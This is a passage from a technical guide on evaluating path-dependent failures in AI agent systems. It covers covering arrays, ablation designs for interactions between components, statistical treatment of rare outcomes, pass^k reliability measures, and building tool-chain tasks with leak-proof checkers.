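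Evaluators should rule out impossible combinations before building the array. In the small example, suppose the adapter doesn't fit the large model. Deleting the second test would also remove the only test of tool A with the large model and the only test of tool A with the adapter on. A new array needs five tests, even though the number of possible combinations falls from eight to six. Programs such as ACTS and PICT can generate these arrays. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example in which 9 of 34 valid tests cover all the valid pairs.

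### How many settings a failure usually involves

Covering arrays work well if most failures depend on only a few factors. The main evidence comes from Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, their 2001 study of medical devices found that software failures involved one to four interacting factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that in later work, one or two factors caused most failures, progressively fewer failures involved larger numbers of factors, and nearly all involved six or fewer. NIST recommends covering combinations of four to six factors when strong assurance is necessary, but acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

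This pattern may not hold for AI agents. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) noted that nobody can know in advance how many conditions a failure will need, and suggested relying on the failure history of similar systems. Compound AI systems are too new to have much failure history. *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved* (Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues, 2016) is more worrying for path dependence. It compares simple bugs with "Mandelbugs", which depend on at least one indirect factor and are usually hard to reproduce, and suggests that Mandelbugs need more factors to trigger them. A failure that depends on what an earlier step left behind sounds much more like a Mandelbug than a simple bug, so it may also need more factors.

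Researchers have applied covering arrays to deep learning. *TestifAI* (2026) describes work that tests models on pairs of input distortions, and notes that the method assumes most failures come from small combinations. But distortions of a single input are simpler than chains, because each step in a chain can change the input to the next.

A failure may also be caused by something other than a setting. The program that prints 82 goes wrong because a comment is missing from the prefix, and a table of tools, tiers and adapters has no column for that. Testers can add columns for conditions they suspect matter, such as whether the unit is visible, or whether the last tool succeeded, failed with an error or failed silently, but the table will still leave out any condition they haven't thought of.

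### Covering the order of events

A related method, the sequence covering array, covers orders instead of settings. NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* defines it as a set of tests that together include every possible order of any t events, with other events allowed in between. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2012 for problems such as connecting devices to a factory controller, where an operator may connect them in the wrong order.

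Twelve tools, each used once, can run in 12! = 479,001,600 different orders. Two tests are enough to cover both orders of every pair of tools, if the second test runs the tools in the reverse order of the first. For 12 events, NIST lists an array of 16 tests that covers every order of any three events, and an array of 86 tests that covers every order of any four.

The two-test array leaves most pairs separated by other tools. Twelve tools form 132 ordered pairs, and each test places only 11 of them next to each other, so two tests include 22. Covering all 132 would take at least 12 tests. NIST argues that adjacency often doesn't matter, because failure reports typically describe a problem that occurs when one event happens any time after another. In the revenue example, a conversion at any time before the search removes the unit. Agents can be more sensitive to distance, however, because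 some harnesses remove old tool outputs from the context. *Ensuring Reliability through Combinatorial Sequence Coverage* (Raunak, Kuhn and Kacker, 2025) discusses separate measures for adjacent and non-adjacent orders, and evaluators should report which one they used.

Prerequisites often rule out the reversed order. In the revenue example, if writing the program has to come last, only two of the six orders of searching, converting and programming are possible. The tester can swap the search and the conversion but can't reverse the whole chain. The arrays in NIST's library also use each event once, so they don't cover chains in which an agent repeats a search after an error.

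In a long test, an early failure can affect every later step. If the second of 12 tools corrupts a file, the remaining ten run in a damaged environment. All later pairs still count as covered in the array, although none of those pairs has been tested under normal conditions. Shorter chains reduce this problem but require more tests.

### Logs, expert judgement and automated search

Coverage gives equal weight to harmless and dangerous pairs of settings, regardless of how often users encounter them. Evaluators can partly correct for this by choosing chains in other ways.

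Logs of real use show which paths the system takes and how often. Reading them takes little compute, and Bhardwaj shows that some tests, including measurements of coverage, can use recorded runs without running the agent again. But logs can't include a path that a new component has just made possible, and they often miss rare ones. A path that occurs once in 10,000 runs has a 37% chance of being absent from a log of 10,000 runs, because 0.9999^10,000 is about 0.37. A service that handles a million requests a day would take that path about 100 times a day.

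Experts can start from the worst outcomes and work backwards through the graph, asking which components could delete data, spend money or send information outside the organisation. This directs effort to rare chains with serious consequences, which logs and pairwise coverage may both miss. If experts also know the rules by which capabilities combine, they can compute the closure to confirm which outcomes are reachable. However, they can miss links they don't know about. An expert who had read only the top file of windows-95-web-designer would have no reason to consider most of its 1,938 components.

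Automated search can find chains that nobody thought of. *FLARE* (2026) uses coverage-guided fuzzing, which generates many inputs and measures the behaviour they reach to guide further tests. The failures it found in multi-agent systems included 16 involving tool calls and 4 in which agents spoke in the wrong order. The comparison lists no such failures for three other fuzzing programs. Two of these alter inputs byte by byte, which tends to break the format and stop the agents from interacting at all. An automated search therefore needs to produce inputs that still make sense.

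A search finds only the failures that its checks can detect. If a program wrongly prints 82 but runs without an error, a checker that looks only for crashes or missing tool calls would accept it. The number of failures found is also a poor measure of how often users will meet them, because the search is designed to try unusual inputs.

A sensible order is to test the chains that experts consider most serious, then the most common paths in the logs, and then use a covering array for the rest. Search is most useful once the checks can detect a wrong result that looks like a success. There is little evidence on how to divide the budget among the four methods, since none of these studies compares them all on the same system.

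### Forbidden combinations and forced paths

Evaluators should leave out combinations that can't run, such as an adapter whose matrices have the wrong dimensions for the large model. They should keep combinations that are possible but against the rules, at least for chains that could cause serious harm. For example, a policy that bars the small model from sending email may fail, and evaluators would never find this out if their test list excluded everything the policy forbids.

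Testers may also need to test a path that the router permits but seldom chooses. If the router sends a database deletion to the small model in one run out of 200, testers would need about 4,000 ordinary runs to see that path 20 times, but only 20 runs if they force the router's choice. The path is worth testing because a price change, an outage of the large model or an update to the router could suddenly make it common. An attacker might also learn to write requests that trigger it.

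The same approach works for tools. *AgentCheck* (2026) replaces a tool's response with one the tester chose, then lets the agent continue. In 120 scenarios with five agents, bad data that arrived without an error message was a major concern. AgentCheck introduces one fault at a time, so it hasn't tested failures that need two faults or that spread from one tool to another.

Forcing a path answers only part of the question. The overall chance of harm by a given path is

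P(harm by this path) = P(path) × P(harm | path)

P(path) is the activation rate, or how often the system follows the path when left to choose. Forced runs estimate only the second factor, the probability of harm once the system follows the path. If 6 of 20 forced runs cause harm, that estimate is 30%. With an activation rate of one in 200, the path would cause harm in an estimated 0.15% of all runs.

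This multiplication works only if the forced runs resemble the runs in which the router would have chosen the path. A router might give deletions to the small model only when the request looks simple. Forcing every deletion through the small model would then give it harder requests than it normally receives, and would probably overstate the risk. If the logs contain even a few runs in which the router chose the path, testers can base the forced runs on similar requests. Without such examples, the forced runs still show what could happen on that path, but multiplying their result by an activation rate could be badly misleading.

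## Setting up the comparison and deciding how many runs to make

After choosing a chain, evaluators need to know whether a result comes from it or would have occurred without it. To find out, they have to run the same tasks with parts of the chain removed.

### Five conditions

For a chain that depends on two components, A and B, five conditions separate most of the possible explanations:

| Condition | Who chooses the path | What the result shows |
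|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | The system | How often the outcome occurs anyway |
| A alone | The system | What A adds without B |
| B alone | The system | What B adds without A |
| Both, free | The system | What the system does when it has both |
| Both, prescribed | The tester | Whether the chain works when the system follows it |

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) used this design for pairs of skill packages in which one finds a target and the other can act on it. In the free condition, the agent receives an ordinary task that never tells it to combine the two. In the prescribed condition, the instructions specify both skills and what to do with the target. The prescribed condition is a positive control, which checks that the chain can run in the test environment. If the outcome occurs only in this condition, the system can carry out the chain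 but rarely does so without being told to. If it occurs in neither, the environment may be broken. The study ran 150 cases five times in each condition, for a total of 3,750 runs per model.

Xie and colleagues count a run only if the second skill acts on the same target that the first one found, which excludes runs where the agent used both skills for unrelated reasons. But a run with one skill can hardly satisfy that rule, so the rule itself is partly responsible for low scores in the isolated conditions. It is safer to score the outcome in all five conditions (whether the file is gone or the figure is right) and to record the link between the skills as a separate measure.

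Everything except A and B should stay the same. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if the prompt, task subset, token budget or harness version changes along with the component, subtracting one score from the other no longer isolates the component's effect. The condition with neither A nor B is the easiest to get wrong. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tests three tools in all eight combinations, but uses a one-shot answer as the case with no tools, arguing that an agent loop without tools amounts to ordinary text generation. A loop also gives the model more turns to revise its work, so that comparison could mix the effects of the tools and the loop. A router has no "off" setting, so testers have to fix one model for every step, and the router will look better against a fixed small model than against a fixed large one.

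### The interaction

The first four conditions give a measure of how far the combined result exceeds what the parts add separately:

interaction = P(both) − P(A alone) − P(B alone) + P(neither)

For example, a system might succeed 2% of the time on a set of difficult file tasks with neither part, 4% with the search tool alone, 6% with the adapter alone and 40% with both. The search tool alone adds 2 percentage points to the baseline and the adapter alone adds 4, so the combined system would score 8% if their effects added up. The interaction is the difference between the actual 40% and that 8%, which is 40 − 4 − 6 + 2 = 32 percentage points.

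*What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) describes the same quantity as a difference in differences and notes that it isn't a success rate. In the example, the adapter adds 4 points without the search tool and 36 points with it, and 36 − 4 is again 32.

Many evaluations skip the "neither" condition and remove one part at a time from the full system. Here that would attribute 36 points to the adapter and 34 to the search tool, a total of 70 points from a system that scores 40%. In a real example from *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026), switching off one feedback channel lowered an agent's score by 6.00 points and switching off another lowered it by 2.83, but switching off both lowered it by only 3.50, an interaction of 5.33 points. Each condition had 600 results, and if these were independent, the standard error of the interaction would be about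 4 points, so the true value could easily be zero.

An estimate of an interaction is noisier than an estimate of a simple difference because it combines the sampling error of four conditions instead of two. To measure both with the same precision, testers need roughly twice as many runs per condition for the interaction, though they need fewer to detect a large one. With 100 independent runs per condition, the 32-point interaction in the invented case would have a standard error of about 6 points.

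The number of conditions doubles with each extra part. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tests four parts, which gives 16 combinations. It runs eight of them, chosen to keep each part's own effect separate from the effects of pairs, plus three extra configurations. However, this kind of design mixes up the interaction of the first two parts with the interaction of the last two, which matters for chains. Testers can learn that some pair matters, but they need more runs to find out which.

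A positive interaction can occur without path dependence. Suppose a task has two steps, each of which succeeds 20% of the time without its component and 80% with it, and neither step affects the other. The success rate is then 4% with neither component, 16% with either one and 64% with both. The interaction is 36 percentage points, but only because the task needs both steps. On a ratio scale there is no interaction, since each component multiplies the success rate by four and the two together multiply it by sixteen. In the file example, the search tool doubles the baseline and the adapter triples it, which predicts 12% on a ratio scale, so the 40% is higher than either scale predicts. Evaluators should publish all four success rates so that readers can check the interaction on both scales.

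### Floors and ceilings

Success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, and this distorts interactions near either end. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office agents in simulated workspaces, compared two kinds of scaffolding that it calls "skills" and "meta". With Gemini 3.1 Pro in one harness, skills raised task success by 47 points and meta by 54, from a baseline near zero. Adding those effects would predict a score above 100%, so the interaction of −51 points had to be negative and doesn't mean that the two interfere with each other. According to the paper, either kind of scaffolding was enough for the tasks within the model's reach, and the rest were too hard.

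If the outcome stays at its minimum in some conditions, the interaction may be impossible to measure. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) tested all eight on/off combinations of three mechanisms to see which ones let contamination spread. Without the first mechanism, contamination stayed at 0%, so those four combinations gave no information about how the other two affect each other. The paper reports no interaction and withdraws one reported in an earlier version because the run-level data behind it are unavailable.

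A small pilot can find tasks of middling difficulty for testing useful abilities. When the test is for rare harms, the isolated conditions will usually produce harm rates at or near zero whatever the tester does, so the tester has to work out how many runs are needed to trust a result of zero.

### Matching tokens, turns and time

A system with two components tends to take more turns and produce more text than a system with one, and the extra work might explain its better score. Giving both systems the same limits doesn't guarantee that they do the same amount of work. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) cites an earlier study that matched the maximum number of iterations and the average number of reasoning tokens, yet the single agent took 7.2 turns on average and the centrally coordinated group took 27.7. The newer paper instead enforces a limit on everything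 the system's models generate in each run, including hidden reasoning, tool-call arguments and messages between agents.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) finds that the token counts providers report are unreliable, so it gives each system the same requested budget instead. Its results with Gemini 2.5 Flash show the weakness of that approach. At a requested budget of 100 thinking tokens, a sequence of agents answered 46% of questions correctly and a single agent 33%. But the sequence also wrote about 527 visible words, compared with 138 for the single agent, so it was probably doing much of its reasoning outside the budget. From 1,000 tokens upwards, the single agent was slightly ahead.

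Testers should cap total output, turns and running time in every condition, and record what each run used. They should also count the runs that hit a limit, because if many of the composed runs do, the score partly reflects the limit.

Tool descriptions also take up context, so the condition with both components starts with a longer prompt. Padding the shorter prompts with filler could itself affect the results, since irrelevant text alone broke the numbering in Serval's ledger experiment. A better check is to repeat a few runs with a larger context allowance and see whether the gap changes.

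### How often the path occurs, and what happens when it does

Xie and colleagues write the earlier formula for the risk of a path as

r = a × q

where a is the activation rate and q is the probability of harm once the system is on the path. The formula also works for outcomes that aren't harmful.

If a path has a = 0.02 and q = 0.5, then r = 0.01. When the system selects its own path, the chance of missing the outcome in n runs is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 299 runs. When testers force the path, the chance is 0.5ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at five runs. Five unforced runs would have only a 4.9% chance of showing the outcome at least once.

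The 299 free runs test whether the outcome turns up in ordinary use, and the five forced runs test whether it can happen at all once the system is on the path. Neither set gives a good estimate of the rate. For example, one occurrence in 299 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 0.01% to almost 2%.

Measuring a and q separately makes better use of the budget. In 1,000 free runs, testers would expect the system to take the path 20 times but produce the outcome only 10 times, so a is easier to estimate than r. Another 100 runs in which they force the path would give a good estimate of q, provided these resemble the runs in which the system takes the path by itself.

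An agent instructed to follow a path may refuse or do something else. Xie and colleagues' attack success rate averages over every run in a condition, whether or not the agent completed the path, so in the free condition it estimates r. To estimate q, testers can record which runs followed the path and count only those, or have the harness make the routing choices.

### What a zero means

If an outcome never occurs in 50 runs, the usual formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives zero, as if the result were certain. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, caution that an estimate of zero doesn't establish that the true probability is zero. An exact 95% interval avoids the problem. Its upper end is the rate p at which a result of no occurrences would still have a 2.5% chance:

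(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025

For 50 runs, p is about 7%. Other numbers of runs give these limits:

| Runs with no occurrence | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 52% |
| 20 | 17% |
| 50 | 7.1% |
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 300 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |

Small counts also make conditions hard to compare. If an outcome occurs in 0 of 50 runs with A alone and 3 of 50 with both parts, Fisher's exact test (a standard test for small counts) gives a p-value of 0.24, so chance could explain the difference. The p-value would fall below 0.05 only if the outcome occurred in at least 6 of the 50 runs with both parts.

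These calculations assume independent runs. Repeated attempts at one task share its wording, files and difficulty, so they reveal little about other tasks. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of an average success rate over M tasks with N runs each:

variance = τ²/M + σ²/(MN)

Here τ² measures how much the true success rate differs between tasks, and σ² is the average variance of a single run within a task. Extra runs of the same tasks shrink only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu found a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which greatly understates the error. By the same formula, repeating 20 such tasks more times could not bring the error below about 6.5 points, but running 400 different tasks once each would bring it to 2.5.

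Adding tasks is therefore usually better than adding runs per task. The exception is when the question concerns only those 20 tasks, for example because they are a company's fixed list of workflows. The first term then disappears, and the standard error in the simulation is about 2 points.

Testers should use the same tasks in every condition and resample whole tasks. *RRSI* (2026) draws tasks at random with replacement, recalculates the difference between two systems on those tasks, repeats this 10,000 times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the differences. The same procedure works for the interaction. If an outcome never occurred in a condition, it won't occur in any resample of that condition either, so the procedure fails and testers need the exact interval instead.

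Even a carefully computed interval may leave out some variation. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reran an unchanged system on the same tasks three days later. The average score didn't change, but the interval for the change ran from −7.0 to +7.3 points, and the paper treats differences of a few points on that benchmark as ordinary variation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) notes that many agent benchmarks report a single run with no confidence interval, which leaves readers even less able to check the results.

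### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated runs also show how consistent a system is. Two measures with confusingly similar names summarise this. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For a system that succeeds 80% of the time on a task, with k = 4:

pass@4 = 1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.8%

pass^4 = 0.8⁴ = 41%

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, for customer-service agents that use tools. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, was already common in code generation, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that works. In customer service, a customer whose refund goes wrong isn't helped if another attempt would have succeeded.

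If a task has n runs and c successes, Yao and colleagues estimate the two measures as

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 8 successes in 10 runs, the estimate of pass^4 is 70/210, or 33%. Raising the observed 80% to the fourth power gives 41%, but Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut is too high on average.

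Testers should calculate both measures for each task and then average them across tasks, because the average success rate hides differences between tasks. In Yao and colleagues' 2024 results, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at retail tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. With a 61% success rate on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the agent must have been close to perfect on some tasks and poor on others.

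The measure is still in use, for instance in *CAST* (2026), which trains tool-calling agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task from two benchmarks. They found that even recent models often fail tasks they can solve, and that agents tend to choose similar kinds of action in each run but vary the order. For path-dependent chains, one run per task may therefore show only one of several orders the system uses.

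The right measure depends on who is harmed by a failure. Pass^k suits a service that must work every time. For a harmful outcome, the equivalent of pass@k is more relevant, since one occurrence may be enough. If an outcome has a 1% chance of occurring on each attempt, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once.

### When "cannot" is a fair conclusion

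A zero in all five conditions may reflect a poor prompt or a confusing tool description instead of a real limit. Elicitation means working on the prompts, tools and settings until the system performs about as well as it can. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the industry body Frontier Model Forum separates three kinds of failure: problems that are easy to fix, such as bad prompting; limitations that some adversaries could overcome in some settings; and fundamental constraints. Only a fundamental constraint justifies saying that the system "cannot" do the task. The Forum suggests matching the elicitation effort to what a realistic adversary would invest, and giving results an expiry date because prompting methods and tools keep improving.

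More runs don't make up for a bad configuration. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, gave Qwen3-8B questions that require two searches. For a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, the original harness repeated the question as its second search, and the model never reached the necessary document in 128 runs. An optimised harness, which searched for what the first step had found, reached the document in 125 of 128 runs, and the model answered correctly in 122. The first result was strong evidence that the model would reach the document less than about 3% of the time with the original harness, but no evidence about what it could do with a better one.

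Optimising a harness can also make a system lose abilities. On a legal benchmark, Kim and colleagues' optimised harness raised the single-attempt score of a 20-billion-parameter model by 25 points. Over 64 attempts, though, the model solved 56 of 100 tasks with the optimised harness and 53 with the original, and with the optimised harness it never solved four tasks that it had solved with the original. Most of the gain in single-attempt score came from solving the same tasks more often. Before claiming that a system can't do a task, an evaluator should therefore try several configurations many times each, including the unoptimised one.

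Knowing when to stop searching is hard. In *HarnessFlow* (2026), an automated search raised the average best score on its selection tasks to 71.5% after three candidates per benchmark and to 74.2% by round 15. On four of six benchmarks, the best harness first appeared in round 10 or later, so a tester who stopped at the first plateau could have missed it. A reasonable approach is to fix the search budget in advance and report how much the score improved in the last part of the search.

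Searching over many configurations can inflate the reported success rate, because the best of many scores is partly luck. Suppose 20 configurations are equally good and each has a 50% chance of success on every task. If testers run each one once on 50 tasks, the highest score will be about 63% on average. If they then reran the winner on new tasks, it would score about 50%.

Gains on the tasks used to develop or choose a configuration can fail to carry over to new tasks. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), two configurations of a coding agent looked promising on 30 tasks, but neither lead reappeared on 40 new ones, although both configurations had changed in between. *EMHO* (2026), which optimises harnesses for robots and other embodied agents, found that later rounds of several searches kept or improved their scores on the search tasks while scores on other tasks levelled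 off or fell. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) examined a prompt that an optimiser called GEPA had expanded from 5 lines to 103, with lessons about individual tasks. The agent's score on the search tasks rose from 62.5% to 70.8%, but on a larger set that included new tasks it scored 54.5%, below the original agent's 56.8%. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi work for a company whose own optimiser won the comparison, and the gap between 54.5% and 56.8% is small enough to come from one or two runs, so the task-specific text in the prompt is better evidence of overfitting than the scores are.

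A single success found during a long search can still refute the claim that a system cannot do a task, as long as the prompt didn't contain the answer. Fresh tasks are necessary for estimating how often the system succeeds and how large the interaction is. Testers will overestimate the interaction if they tune the combined system but leave the isolated conditions with their first prompts. They should give each condition the same search budget on one set of tasks and take its final score from another set.

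## Testing sequences of tool calls

The comparisons described so far can only provide evidence about a chain if the task requires that chain. A language model can often complete a task without its tools, using what it learned in training or by working out the answer.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TOOLMATH*, turned the steps of worked solutions to mathematics problems into small Python programs that a model can call. The model sees each tool's name, description and required inputs, but not its code. The benchmark has 7,699 questions and 12,369 tools. Choi and colleagues tested models with the intended tools for each question, with those tools plus distractors taken from other questions, and with distractors alone. With five distractors per question, some of the results were:

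| Model | Accuracy with intended tools | Accuracy with distractors only | Questions with a tool call, intended tools | Questions with a tool call, distractors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 3.9% | 0.3% |
| Claude-4.6 | 98.4% | 97.8% | 65.6% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6% | 56.3% | 89.1% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.9% | 49.8% | 86.4% | 67.2% |

Removing the intended tools barely changed GPT-5's accuracy, because GPT-5 hardly used them. Its 99.2% accuracy therefore does not show that it is excellent at chaining mathematical tools, since it solved nearly all of the problems without any. Even GPT-4o-mini, which called a tool on most questions, lost only 8 points when the intended tools were removed.

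Choi and colleagues kept a question if at least one correct run used an intended tool. This filter removes questions whose tools are useless, but it keeps questions that a model can solve without tools. They also built a harder set of 329 questions with human-written tools, where removing the intended tools hurt performance much more, especially on questions with many steps.

### Building a task that needs every call

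Arithmetic is a poor basis for this kind of test, since the answer follows from the question. A better task depends on facts that exist only in the test environment. Suppose a shop keeps a database of customers and refunds, and an agent has three tools:

- **find_customer** takes a name and returns an ID.
- **get_credit** takes an ID and returns the amount the shop owes that customer.
- **send_refund** takes an ID and an amount, and adds a row to the refund table.

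The request is "Refund Mara Quist everything we owe her." The refund needs an ID and an amount. Only get_credit supplies the amount, and it needs the ID, which only find_customer supplies. A successful run therefore has to call find_customer, then get_credit, and then issue the refund.

Before each run, a script creates a new ID of eight characters, drawn from 32 symbols, and a new amount between €100.00 and €999.99. There are about 1.1 trillion possible IDs and 90,000 possible amounts, so the agent has almost no chance of guessing them. It also can't recall them from its training data or an earlier run. The script saves both values for the checker. It also adds other customers, including a second person called Quist, so that the checker can catch a refund to the wrong customer.

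The tester should try out the checker before using any model. The checker should pass a short program that makes the three correct calls, and fail one that does nothing, one that refunds the wrong amount, and one that sends the correct refund twice.

With the checker working, the tester runs the agent under some altered conditions:

| Change | Expected success rate | Likely cause of a different result |
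|---|---|---|
| Remove find_customer | 0% | The ID is visible somewhere else |
| Remove get_credit | 0% | The amount is visible somewhere else |
| Remove send_refund | 0% | The checker accepts a claim that the refund went through |
| Put the ID and amount in the request | Near 100% | The refund tool or its description is faulty |

Suppose the agent still succeeds in 15 of 50 runs without get_credit. The transcripts show that the agent tried to refund €10,000, received the error "exceeds available credit of €412.70", and then refunded €412.70. The error revealed the amount, so the tester shortens the message to "refund rejected" and repeats the runs.

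An agent might also give up as soon as it notices that a tool is missing, and so miss a leak. Software can check for such leaks by searching the complete transcripts for the secret values. In every run, the amount should first appear in the output of get_credit.

The tester can also measure each step alone by supplying the outputs that the earlier steps would have provided. If the three steps succeed 99%, 98% and 97% of the time, the product rule gives an expected success rate of 94% for the chain. A measured rate of 80% would suggest that the agent has trouble carrying values from one call to the next, or that the longer context is causing errors.

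The tester can lengthen the chain without making any step harder. The customer's record can hold the ID of a second account instead of the credit amount, the second account can hold the ID of a third, and so on until the last one holds the amount. Each extra account adds one more call of the same kind. To add a state dependency, the tester can also lock the account so that the agent has to unlock it before the refund.

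### Four ways to score a run

Every scoring method rejects some valid runs and accepts some wrong ones. In the refund task, typical mistakes would be:

| What the score uses | A valid run it may reject | A wrong run it may accept |
|---|---|---|
| Match to a reference sequence | The agent also reads the purchase history, or checks the refund afterwards | The agent makes the right calls, but the refund fails silently |
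| Checks on intermediate states | The agent gets the amount from a source the checks don't cover | The agent passes every check and then sends the refund twice |
| Final state of the database | The agent sends two refunds that add up to the right amount | The agent sends the right refund after reading other customers' private records |
| A judging model | The agent takes an unusual but correct route | The agent describes a refund that it never sent |

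A reference match is even weaker if it compares only the names of the tools, since it would then accept a refund of any amount. Partial matching has a different problem. A common measure, F1, combines the share of the agent's tools that are in the reference (precision, P) with the share of the reference tools that the agent used (recall, R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that uses all three expected tools, plus two others to read the purchase history and confirm the refund, has a precision of 3/5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.75. An agent that finds the customer and the credit but never sends the refund fails the task, yet it gets a higher F1 of 0.80 because its precision is 1 and its recall is 2/3.

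For most tasks, the final state should decide whether a run succeeded. Comparing the whole database with the expected one, not just the refund table, catches unwanted changes elsewhere. Reads don't change the database, so the tester also needs the call log to catch unwanted ones. Intermediate checks help find where a failed run stopped. Reference sequences make sense when the order is itself a requirement, for example if the shop's staff must confirm a customer's identity before sending money. A judging model suits qualities that are hard to check with software, such as whether the agent explained the refund clearly. It should see the final database as well as the transcript.

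### Where the scores disagree

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RecToolBench*, report several of these scores for the same runs. Their 1,288 tasks are vague requests for recommendations of products or places. In the serial tasks, an agent might look up a user's history, get the details of a past purchase, and then filter other items by its brand and price range. These are some of the results on serial tasks:

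| Model | Calls in the correct format | Calls that ran and returned something | Tool overlap with the reference (F1) | Judge's score for grounding (0 to 1) | Runs that found the target item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 92.2% | 57.1% | 0.22 | 59.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 97.0% | 88.0% | 60.2% | 0.29 | 52.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 89.2% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 0.47 | 21.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 88.3% | 99.8% | 44.8% | 0.33 | 93.3% |
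| GPT-5.4 | 93.7% | 98.5% | 50.4% | 0.62 | 96.7% |

Llama-3.1-8B formatted its calls better than GPT-5.4 did, and 92% of its calls ran and returned something, but it found the target item far less often. A valid call can still contain the wrong brand or an ID unrelated to the previous result.

Overlap with the reference sequences would rank Qwen-2.5-7B above GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 found the target almost twice as often. GPT-5.4 made about 12 calls per task, while the reference sequences averaged three. Chen, Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in their parallel tasks. The stronger models called extra tools to gather more evidence, which lowered their overlap but improved their recommendations.

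The judge's scores also don't match the outcomes. Gemma-3-4B scored higher than Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on grounding, meaning how well the tool results support an answer, but Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite found the target more than four times as often. One possible reason for the mismatch is that a judge can give a good grounding score to an answer that claims very little.

Finding the target isn't a perfect measure either. Each task has one target item, taken from a real user's activity, but a request for "some camera stuff" could have many good answers. The measure also counts the target as found if it appears anywhere in the results, so an agent that retrieves more items is more likely to succeed.

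These results don't show that dependence between calls caused Llama-3.1-8B's failures. The model did even worse on the parallel tasks, where it found 28% of the targets, and GPT-5.4 also did much better on the serial tasks (97%) than on the parallel ones (44%). However, the two sets of tasks differ in too many ways to compare directly. The small models also usually made one call per round until they reached the round limit, so a higher limit might have changed their scores.

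The length of a reference sequence can also be a misleading guide to how many calls a model needs. *VTC-Bench* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 680 questions about images, with 32 tools for operations such as rotating a picture or detecting edges. The reference sequences average five calls. Gemini-3.0-Flash made only 1.9 calls per question and answered 50.7% correctly, close to the benchmark's best score of 51.2%. GPT-5.2 made 13.2 calls per question, of which about 2.2 contributed to its answer, and scored 40.7%.

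Zhu and colleagues regard both patterns as poor planning. That is plausible for GPT-5.2, which seems to have worked mostly by trial and error. It is less convincing for Gemini-3.0-Flash, which scored 46.5% without tools and so evidently didn't need them for many of the questions. Some correct answers will also be guesses, because nearly four-fifths of the questions are multiple-choice.

### Choosing the tools and using them

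An agent can fail because it picks the wrong tools or because it misuses the right ones. Evaluators can test tool selection by adding distractor tools, and can test tool use separately by giving the agent only the tools it needs.

In ToolMATH, adding five distractors to the intended tools lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 57.9% to 55.3%, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 59.6% to 60.6%. Both models got about 40% of questions wrong with only the intended tools available, so picking the right tools from a list can't have been their main difficulty. Distractors that closely resembled the intended tools did more harm on questions with many steps.

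Choi and colleagues also measure retention, the share of a model's correct answers with the intended tools that stay correct after the tool list changes. With distractors added, average retention was 91% for Qwen2.5-7B, 90% for GPT-4o-mini and 70% for Llama 3-8B. The losses these figures imply probably overstate the harm, because a model's answers can vary from run to run. If a model had an 80% chance of success on every question, repeating the same test would give a retention of about 80%. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose slightly with five distractors, which suggests that new correct answers made up for the lost ones. Testers should therefore run the test with the original tool list twice and use the retention between the two runs as the baseline.

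Zhu and colleagues went further and put the reference sequence for each question in the prompt. This modestly improved the scores of Gemini-3.0-Flash and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and made almost no difference to DeepEyes, a smaller model trained to use image tools. Zhu and colleagues conclude that current models struggle to work out the logic of a multi-step task even when they know the right tools.

There are other possible explanations. The models may not have followed the sequence, since the prompt only told them that they could refer to it. They may also have chosen bad settings for the tools or misread the processed image. To test whether they misread it, the harness could run the reference calls itself, with the correct settings, and give the model the final image. If the model still fails, it has trouble interpreting the image. Otherwise, its trouble is in making the calls.

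### When a model avoids long chains

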